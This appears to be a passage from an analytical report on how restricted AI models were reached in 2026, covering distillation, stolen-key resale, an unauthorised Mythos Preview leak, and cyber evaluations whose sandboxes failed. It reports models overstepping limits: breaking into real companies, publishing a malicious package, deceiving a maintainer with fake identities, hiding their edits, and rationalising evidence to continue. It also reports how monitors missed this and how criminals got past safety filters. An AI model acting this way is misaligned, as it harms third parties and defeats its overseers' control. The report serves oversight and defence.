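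DeepSeek became famous for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Even at $1 each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have added less than 3% to that figure. But DeepSeek may have taken far more from other developers, and producing equally good data without a stronger model might have cost it much more than buying the answers did.

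The most disputed case is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model that Moonshot released in preview on July 16, 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests but remained behind Fable 5. Six days later Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models. Moonshot had not commented by July 23, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留* (2026). The September advisory repeated Kratsios's claim and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data.

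Sceptics argued in ASCII.jp that 15 days was too short for a large campaign, since Fable had been available only since July 1. This objection is weaker than it seems, because customers also had Fable briefly in June before Anthropic suspended it, and a laboratory with accounts and prompts ready could collect a great deal of data in two weeks. Moonshot is much less likely to have been able to train a model of K3's size from scratch in that time, so any Fable data probably affected only the last stages of training. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

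Some public evidence connects K3 to Claude. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. K3 therefore probably learned from text written by Claude. But Moonshot could have collected that text from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February, or from conversations that other people had posted online. K3's use of the name doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or how much it improved K3.

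Measuring that improvement would require training K3 again without the disputed data and comparing the two versions. Only Moonshot has the records to do this. Other researchers can download K3's parameters and study how it behaves, but the download doesn't include a list of the training text.

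## Stolen keys and the leak of a held-back model

A laboratory that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to open accounts or set up a company. A thief can use somebody else's account instead, and often needs only its API key, a long string of characters that the customer's software sends with every request. The developer's server looks up the account behind the key, checks what that account may use, runs the model and adds the cost to the account's bill. It doesn't normally check who is sending the request, because a key is meant to let software work without a person present.

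Anyone who copies a key can use the owner's access at the owner's expense. If an engineer at a bank in Toronto accidentally publishes code containing the bank's key, a stranger who finds it can use the models the bank pays for, up to the bank's usage limits. If the bank has passed an identity check, the stranger benefits from that too, because their requests look like those of a verified customer.

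The stranger's location might still reveal them, but a relay can hide it. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes someone who wrote to Claude in Russian about a university project to build a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Names in the text pointed to a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services. The requests reached Claude through stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud, and Sysdig, a cloud security company, believes that a bot hosted outside Russia relayed the requests. If so, the student may not have known that the credentials were stolen.

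A stolen cloud login can be more useful than a key for a single model, because it may let the thief switch on models that the victim company has never used. Cloud companies make customers request access to some models, but Sysdig saw attackers try to make these requests with stolen credentials and warned companies not to rely on the step for security. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike. The cloud service at first refused the intruder access to its models, but the intruder then obtained wider permissions and completed the access requirements in the victim's name.

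Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, before the service's rate limits slowed them down. The requests varied in length and went to several models, so CrowdStrike thought many came from the intruder's own customers. The rate limits worked in this case because they didn't depend on knowing who was using the account.

### How keys and servers become exposed

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The total includes model keys as well as credentials for databases, search tools and other services that developers use alongside models. Many of these exposed secrets may never have reached a thief. Leaks of Claude keys rose by 220%, though some of that growth must come from more people using Claude.

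Most exposed keys probably don't work for long. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, reports a search through apps and other files that people had uploaded to a malware-scanning service. The search found 647 keys for AI models, but only three still worked, all for Google's Gemini. Fishbein suspects that developers look for their own keys in such places and cancel them automatically. But many of the files were old, so some keys may have worked for months before anyone cancelled them.

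A thief can do a lot of damage with a key that works for a day. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Better scanning of public code would not stop someone who takes a login from inside a company's network.

Some attackers don't need a credential. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server may accidentally leave the server open to the internet, and anyone who finds it can use the model at the company's expense. Fishbein checked roughly 4,500 servers running various AI programs and found that some servers for each program were open. She also cites a survey by SentinelOne and Censys that counted more than 175,000 exposed servers running one popular program.

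Most of these servers shouldn't count as a way around a model developer's access controls, though they are a security problem for their owners. A stranger who uses an open-weight model on someone else's server has stolen computing time, but could have downloaded the same model legally. The exceptions are servers that act as gateways to commercial models and store the owner's keys. Fishbein found that about 24% of servers running one program were gateways with working keys for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A stranger could use those companies' models without seeing the keys.

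### The resale trade since 2024

The theft of model access is usually called LLMjacking, a name Sysdig gave it in May 2024. In the case Sysdig described, attackers broke into a web server through a known flaw, stole cloud credentials and tried to use Claude. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services, and it worked with a program for sharing many accounts without revealing their keys. Sysdig concluded that the attackers probably meant to sell access, but it had not seen a sale.

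Sysdig later analysed prompts that people had sent using stolen access. About 95% were role-play, much of it sexual, and the rest included the Russian student's coursework and a request for help winning a puzzle game. Sysdig could read only prompts sent through accounts that kept records. A careful attacker who wanted to write malware would be more likely to avoid those accounts, so the 95% may overstate how harmless the use was.

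Microsoft supplied evidence of actual sales. In July 2024, it discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

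Microsoft says the group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, altered the services to get past their safeguards, and resold access with instructions. Some members built the tools, and others supplied them at different prices to customers, who used them to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The stolen keys contributed to this harm, but the customers also needed the group's tools to get around the filters.

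A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users and that the network might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of access. The sender may have wanted to get a rival into trouble, and Microsoft gave no loss figure of its own. These are also allegations in a civil case, not a criminal conviction.

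*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, January 2026) described a more organised business. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and had set up decoy servers that looked carelessly exposed. One set of machines searched the internet for open AI servers, and a second set tested the servers found, usually two to eight hours later. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers for 40–60% below the official price.

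The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but this number is a poor measure of the campaign because the sessions came from several groups, according to Cohen and Fogel's full report. By late January, about 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign aimed at servers that connect models to a company's files and databases. The researchers linked the testing to the marketplace through shared infrastructure. This is reasonable evidence that the two belonged together, but it doesn't establish how many of the marketplace's models came from exposed servers and how many from stolen keys or other sources.

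The following month, Morin (2026) wrote in *LLMjacking* that the campaign confirmed Sysdig's prediction of a commercial market. Morin works for Sysdig and relied on Pillar's research, so her article adds little independent evidence. Google's investigations later in 2026 add more because they connect a particular theft to a particular seller. One reseller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers traced stolen keys to this service and noticed that it had announced several outages, which were probably caused by victims cancelling their keys.

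Google also argued that the reseller could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence of theft, because relays that split subscriptions or collect free credits can offer bigger discounts, and ordinary Chinese relays also undercut the Bizarre Bazaar marketplace. A thief pays almost nothing for access but doesn't need to pass on the full saving if customers will accept a smaller discount.

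### What the victims lose

Some of the most frequently repeated loss figures are estimates of possible charges, not actual bills. Sysdig based its 2024 figure on the highest usage that Amazon's cloud allowed for Claude 2, which was 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, that usage would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. An attacker who did the same in four of the cloud's regions would cost the victim $46,080 a day.

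This is a worst case in which the attacker runs at the limit all day and nobody notices. Sysdig later said the loss could exceed $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. The busiest period Sysdig reported was in July 2024, with 61,000 requests in three hours, but it didn't publish the cost.

Figures from 2026 are better because they come from charges on real accounts. Techzine reported on a three-developer startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services, until someone used its key for two days in February. Google and its security business Mandiant have since published charges from several break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

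| Case | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Maximum usage multiplied by price |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | The earlier estimate, raised for a more expensive model |
| Startup in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 in about two days | A developer's post on Reddit |
| Mandiant's investigations, 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total | Charges observed at victim organisations |
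| A victim whose keys supplied the $60 service, 2026 | Nearly $1 million in under eight hours | Token costs of more than 500,000 requests |

The last two rows may overlap, since the victim who lost nearly $1 million could be the one with the largest total. That victim's requests cost just under $2 each on average, far more than a short question to a chatbot. They were probably long requests, such as those from coding agents, or requests to expensive models.

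These cases show how large a loss can be, but they are a poor guide to the typical loss, because a company is more likely to hire Mandiant after losing $1 million than after losing $500. Victims may also pay less than they were charged, since a cloud company can reduce or cancel a bill. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the startup said Google had offered no such adjustment.

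The bill gives a victim a good chance of discovering the theft. A startup that usually spends $180 a month will notice a bill for $82,314 and can then cancel the key. A thief who does a small amount of work through an account with a large legitimate bill could go unnoticed for much longer.

### The Mythos Preview leak

A stolen key could also give access to a held-back model if the key belonged to an approved customer. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 reportedly relied on a contractor's access instead.

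Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on April 7. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter who feared reprisal. Its reporters also saw documentation, including screenshots, and a live demonstration. The group belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord, and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) said the group was mainly interested in finding out about unreleased AI models.

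The Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic had held the model back so that defenders could use it first, and CISA is one of the most important defenders.

#### Where accounts of the route differ

News reports broadly agree that the group used a contractor's environment (the computer systems an outside company used for its work with Anthropic) and that somebody guessed where the model was hosted. They differ on how much each contributed. Fortune (2026) attributed the group's access "in part" to one member's work for a contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used this member's credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos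 AI model* puts more emphasis on the guess.

Reports also differ on how the group knew what to guess. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this knowledge to a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models and also handled data from AI developers. Hackers had reportedly stolen about 4 TB of Mercor's data. Hackread instead attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with how Anthropic had named other models. Both accounts could be true if the group learned the naming pattern from the Mercor data.

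The outlets also disagree on a smaller point, which is who used the model. Tom's Hardware says the contractor's employee shared it with colleagues, while Fortune and The Decoder say the users were members of the Discord group. Most of these outlets were retelling Bloomberg's story, so their agreement on a detail does not independently confirm it.

The differences matter because they point to different failures. If the employee's job required access to Mythos and they shared their login, Anthropic's main problem was an untrustworthy user. If their job didn't require Mythos but their login opened it once someone guessed the address, Anthropic had given the contractor more access than it needed and was relying on the address staying secret. That is weak protection, because anyone who has seen a few similar addresses may be able to guess it.

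#### Anthropic's response

On April 22, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. It told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

This statement is compatible with the group's account. A user with a contractor's login can send requests to Mythos without breaking into Anthropic's servers, just as a customer can. The statement lowers concern that somebody copied the model's parameters, but it leaves open whether unauthorized people were using the model. Anthropic also did not confirm the group's account, calling the matter a report under investigation.

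The group told Bloomberg that it had used Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware says the group avoided security questions so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and shut it out. This is plausible, because a request for an exploit would stand out more than a request for a web page. But the group has an obvious reason to make itself look harmless. Outsiders can't check its claim, though Anthropic could if it kept records of the requests.

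Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so it is unclear whether it noticed the group before Bloomberg did, whether it found any security work among the requests, and what happened to the contractor. Tom's Hardware reported that the breach may have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models, which is also unresolved.

Anthropic's later rules for approved customers, such as background checks and weekly key changes, would make some kinds of sharing harder. Anthropic introduced them as it opened Mythos to many more customers, so they may be unrelated to the leak. They also apply to customers, while the group reportedly gained access through a company that worked for Anthropic.

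### Contractors as a point of failure

An approved-customer list covers only some of the people who can reach a model. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models, according to CBS News, and the vendors' staff may need access before any customer has it. Each vendor hires its own employees, manages its own computers and may use suppliers of its own. Anthropic can set conditions in the contract, but it relies on the vendor to follow them.

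The Mercor hack shows how long such a chain can get. Tom's Hardware reports that the hackers reached Mercor through an open-source tool that another group had compromised. If the stolen data then helped someone guess where Mythos was, a flaw in a tool used by one supplier contributed to a leak through another, and even perfect security on Anthropic's own servers would not have prevented it.

Contractors have also caused failures unrelated to who could use a model. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner built all four test environments from which Claude models reached the open internet.

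A developer that chooses trustworthy partners still has to plan for a leak, because the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations. If each had given 20 employees access, 1,000 people could have used Mythos. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it or losing a login within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With the 150 organisations that Anthropic was adding in June, the number of people would rise to 4,000 and the chance to about 98%. The number of employees and the individual risk are guesses, and the calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each person's risk is independent.

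Outside software creates similar openings. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers at a company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of other reporting, says the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its models' parameters. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

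The October case is a useful comparison, though it was not a leak of a held-back model. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done, while the Discord group reportedly kept using Mythos for two weeks. A break-in also produces unusual activity that monitoring can catch, but a contractor's employee who logs in and asks the model for a website may appear to be doing their job.

### How much the Mythos case proves

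Bloomberg's live demonstration is strong evidence that people without permission used a held-back model. They seem to have done it with little effort, since the published accounts describe existing access and a good guess rather than a difficult attack on Anthropic's servers. But the route was easy only for somebody who knew the right person, unlike a relay that anyone can pick from a public list.

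The case is much weaker evidence about how often such leaks happen. It became public because someone talked to a reporter, and a criminal group or intelligence service with the same access would have good reason to stay quiet. The number of known leaks is therefore a minimum. The lack of other reports is not evidence that many more leaks exist, because there would also be no reports if there were no other leaks.

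There is also no public evidence that the Mythos leak caused harm. If the group's account is true, a few enthusiasts used a model that could have found serious flaws in widely used software to build websites. With the same access, a more dangerous group could have spent two weeks searching for such flaws before most of the organisations that needed to fix them had the model.

A leak of access is still easier to contain than a leak of the model itself. Anthropic can shut out the Discord group by closing the contractor's access, but the French developer Mistral cannot withdraw a leaked prototype that strangers have already downloaded. Fishbein found the prototype, which Mistral had never officially released, in a library of 35 models on an exposed computer.

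## Misconfigured sandboxes and the systems models reached

The Discord group that used Mythos Preview without permission said it only built websites with it. Between January and July 2026, authorized testers ran models that broke into real companies. Controls on who can use a model could not have prevented this, because the limits on what a model can reach may fail even when every user is trustworthy.

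### How a cyber evaluation works

Developers test a model's hacking skills before release to find out which safeguards it needs. Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag challenges, which security professionals also use for training. The testers invent a company, build a small network for it, and hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on one of the machines. They give the model a computer on that network and tell it to break in and find the flag, without specifying how.

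Several developers pay outside firms to do some of this work. One is Irregular, an Israeli company with about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In one of its challenges, the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a company's database by exploring the company's machines, finding private keys and extracting the data, all while avoiding detection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that before a model's release, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations, typically within two or three days.

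The testers often switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests on public models, because a classifier that stopped the model at the first step would keep them from learning what the model could do without it. In the tests that Anthropic later disclosed, Claude still had its safety training, which teaches the model to avoid harm.

A model in such a test is told to attack and has no filter to block it, so the safety of the test depends mainly on the sandbox, a test environment that should have no connection to real systems. But Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test in a completely sealed sandbox may underestimate what they could do with the model.

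### Six runs out of 141,006

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic started checking its own records two days later. Within another day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On July 27 it notified Irregular, whose environments Claude had been working in, and began contacting the organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

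Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed this on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs, and Mythos 5 and an internal research model accounted for one each. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

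Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic (2026) later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 steps attacking the right machines without finding the flag, then came across the real company's website. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself between actions, it noted that the site was real and that the accounts belonged to real users. It still downloaded their email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account. The model recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network led there.

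Mythos 5 noticed signs that it might be on the real internet, then dismissed them. Its fictional company told new employees to install a package that was not on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package there under that name. When it met PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real upload would not be okay. One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

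Mythos 5 then spent about 1,300 steps getting the package online. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and an email address to open a PyPI account, so at one point it looked for money to pay for the number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. In its reasoning, the model described the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

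The internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, it found the internet and tested whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the machines near its old target were for other contestants. After scanning about 9,000 targets, it broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

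### Whether the models believed it was a simulation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, and it was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped. In September, it withdrew the claim about what the models believed, which it had based on their written reasoning. Closer study suggested that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

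The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies labeled 79% of these items as probably coming from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled evidence this way only three times, or in about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also restarted the model partway through the run with altered evidence. When it was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 11% of restarts, and in about 88% when there were stronger signs that the situation was real. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of restarts either way. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

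Records showing that the company was a real business made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, and it acted against the site in about two-thirds of restarts. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut that share to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading data rather than changing it. A direct note from the operator ended the activity.

The internal model's decision to stop, the most reassuring detail in the July report, may have been luck. When the researchers restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

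These experiments have weaknesses. AI models graded many of the results, and the restarts began partway through transcripts, often after the model had already misbehaved. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate separately. Still, the findings are more credible because they contradicted an explanation that had suited Anthropic better.

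Anthropic also found that its own training had likely contributed to the incidents. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks this was a mistake. In a simulated challenge based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

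### A fourth incident and a missing total

While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. One recorded a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out in January. This break-in also happened in an environment built by Irregular, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

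The model had accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the machine a conflicting network address. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it got administrator access to an unrelated organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

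A working way to quit the task might have prevented this break-in. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model's run and gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Stan points out that almost no other developer could run such a search, and that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. A developer that doesn't search for incidents may therefore have none that it is required to report.

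Irregular had published its post-mortem on August 14. It blamed a single scenario, in which a company name its engineers had invented turned out to match a real domain. It wrote that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, but never gave the total number. It also wrote that its customers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents".

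Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that break-ins are still separate even if they share a cause. He also said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not test anything in the post. Anthropic's report supports his first objection. Its three July incidents each used a different scenario, so a single scenario can't explain them all, and neither the PyPI upload nor the scan of 9,000 targets started with a shared name. The same mistake about internet access could still explain all three.

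The total number of incidents can't be calculated from the published rate, because Irregular also didn't say how many advanced simulations it had run. A rate below 1 in 10,000 would allow at most four incidents in 50,000 simulations, but up to 99 in a million.

Irregular also had at least one affected customer that the public didn't know about when it published its post-mortem. A week earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the post-mortem, Irregular claimed to be publishing after public comments from "all relevant customers". In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular told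 Constantin (2026) that the four developers' cases were the same issue and that it had informed the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's case when it wrote the post-mortem.

Much less is public about how the other developers' models behaved. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one case, in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain and the model exploited the real website. Irregular told Meta that one of Meta's models had broken into a company, and Meta promised a full report. Anthropic has the longest list of known incidents, but it also published the most thorough search, so the list doesn't show that Claude was more prone to such incidents than GPT or Gemini.

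Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four independent failures would have been a problem with the models. The shared supplier explains why four developers had the same kind of accident within months, but not why Mythos 5 kept going. Anthropic thinks a human in its place would probably have realised, at some point between the email accounts and the search for money, that this was no longer an exercise.

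### Tests with a different kind of opening

Other tests in 2026 also ended with models on the internet, but for different reasons.

| Test | How the model reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Claude, GPT, Gemini and a Meta model | The connection was open by mistake | Models broke into real organisations |
| The UK AI Security Institute's test of seven models | The connection was open on purpose | Models targeted real people and projects, but the most serious attempts failed |
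| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | The model used a loophole in the sandbox | It looked up the answer |
| OpenAI's test in July | The models exploited an unknown software flaw | They broke into Hugging Face |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they found that agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs of one challenge.

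In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the agents misused a connection AISI had given them and did not break out of its sandbox.

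Frontier Security, a US research firm, ran the Kimi K3 test independently of AISI, according to Insurance Journal (2026), though it used AISI's free sandbox software. K3 found a way onto the internet without a complex exploit and looked up the solution to its task. It did not hack anyone, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined K3's hacking skills in a separate assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

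That result is mild, and it reflects the sandbox software as much as K3. Frontier Security warned that other models could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. But K3 is an open-weight model, so Moonshot can't limit an unfiltered K3 to a few testers, as Anthropic can with Mythos 5.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face. A correct network setting would have kept Claude inside Irregular's environment, but OpenAI also needed software without that flaw. OpenAI's agents worked together through a secret messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whereas Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents.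 OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the attack but limited them to July 7–13, so their findings can't rule out relevant activity before or after.

No further break-in caused by a misconfigured evaluation appears to have come to light since October. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic that month was a deliberate test by people, so it doesn't belong with these accidents. The lack of new cases is only slightly reassuring, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in.

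### Why the incident rates differ so much

Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs are a rate of about 1 in 23,500. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, which is more than 1,900 times as often. This difference does not establish that opening the internet connection makes a model 1,900 times as dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts. Anthropic might have found many more than six cases using AISI's definition, and AISI might have found few or none using Anthropic's.

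The runs also gave models different opportunities. Anthropic's total covers every run in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, and Claude may have finished most of them without looking for a connection. AISI's runs all involved the same hard challenge with the internet openly available. In some of them, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the challenge. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

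AISI's result depends heavily on one model. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions, which means it took such actions in about 21% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of 35 runs, or about 3%. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of its 141,006 runs that used Mythos 5, so readers can't calculate the model's rate in that report.

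AISI's runs were not independent, so even the comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol needs caution. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A single bad run may therefore have made others worse.

Anthropic's rate is also out of date. The January incident brings the number of runs with a break-in to seven, but it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006, and Anthropic hasn't said how many additional transcripts there were.

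A break-in rate of 1 in 23,500 simulations is a significant risk for a firm that runs thousands of them. If a firm runs 5,000 simulations before each release, and each has that chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is about 19% for a single release and about 88% over ten releases. The real risk varies between models and challenges.

### How a contractor's mistake undermines a careful release

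Developers most tightly restrict access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside cyber evaluators and some early partners work with models whose classifiers Anthropic has reduced. Anthropic tested the classifiers from the public Fable 5 on its three July incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

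An approved tester at Irregular works without those classifiers, which apply even to the student in Shanghai using her relay. The checks on the tester's identity and employer don't cover the network settings on his test machines. If one setting is wrong, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release can act on the open internet, months before the public gets even a restricted version.

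The same risk extends beyond evaluations, because customers with access to Mythos 5 also use it without cyber safeguards. An organisation that gets access to repair its own software could make the same network mistake as Irregular. In August, Anthropic said it was preparing similar rules for these customers.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations off the internet by default and to check the connection before each one. They must also confirm that the model can solve the task, and monitor its actions and network traffic as it works. Testers should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming it has no access. This last change is sensible because the old wording gave Claude a reason to treat everything it found as fake.

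Better instructions probably won't be enough on their own. In Anthropic's restarts, a reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when it came just before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The real runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given at the beginning may have much less effect by the time the model finds an open connection.

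Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the model's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

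Authorised testers started the runs in which the models broke into organisations' systems, and no barred person gained access to a model. The cases also differ from attacks in which a person chooses a victim and uses a model to help. They are evidence that an authorised user can lose control of what a model reaches, but they can't be used to estimate how many people get around a country block or an identity check.

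## Which models attackers have used

If relays, rented identities and stolen keys make serious harm easier, some documented attackers should have used them to reach models they would otherwise have been refused, and their attacks should have depended on those models. An attacker who could have done the same damage with a model that is free to download gained little from getting past Anthropic's controls. Published cases from November 2025 to November 2026 include several attackers who used a model that wasn't open to them, but few reports explain how they got access. One of the widest campaigns ran mostly on a Chinese model that the attackers could use without any workaround.

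### Attacks with Claude, GPT and Gemini

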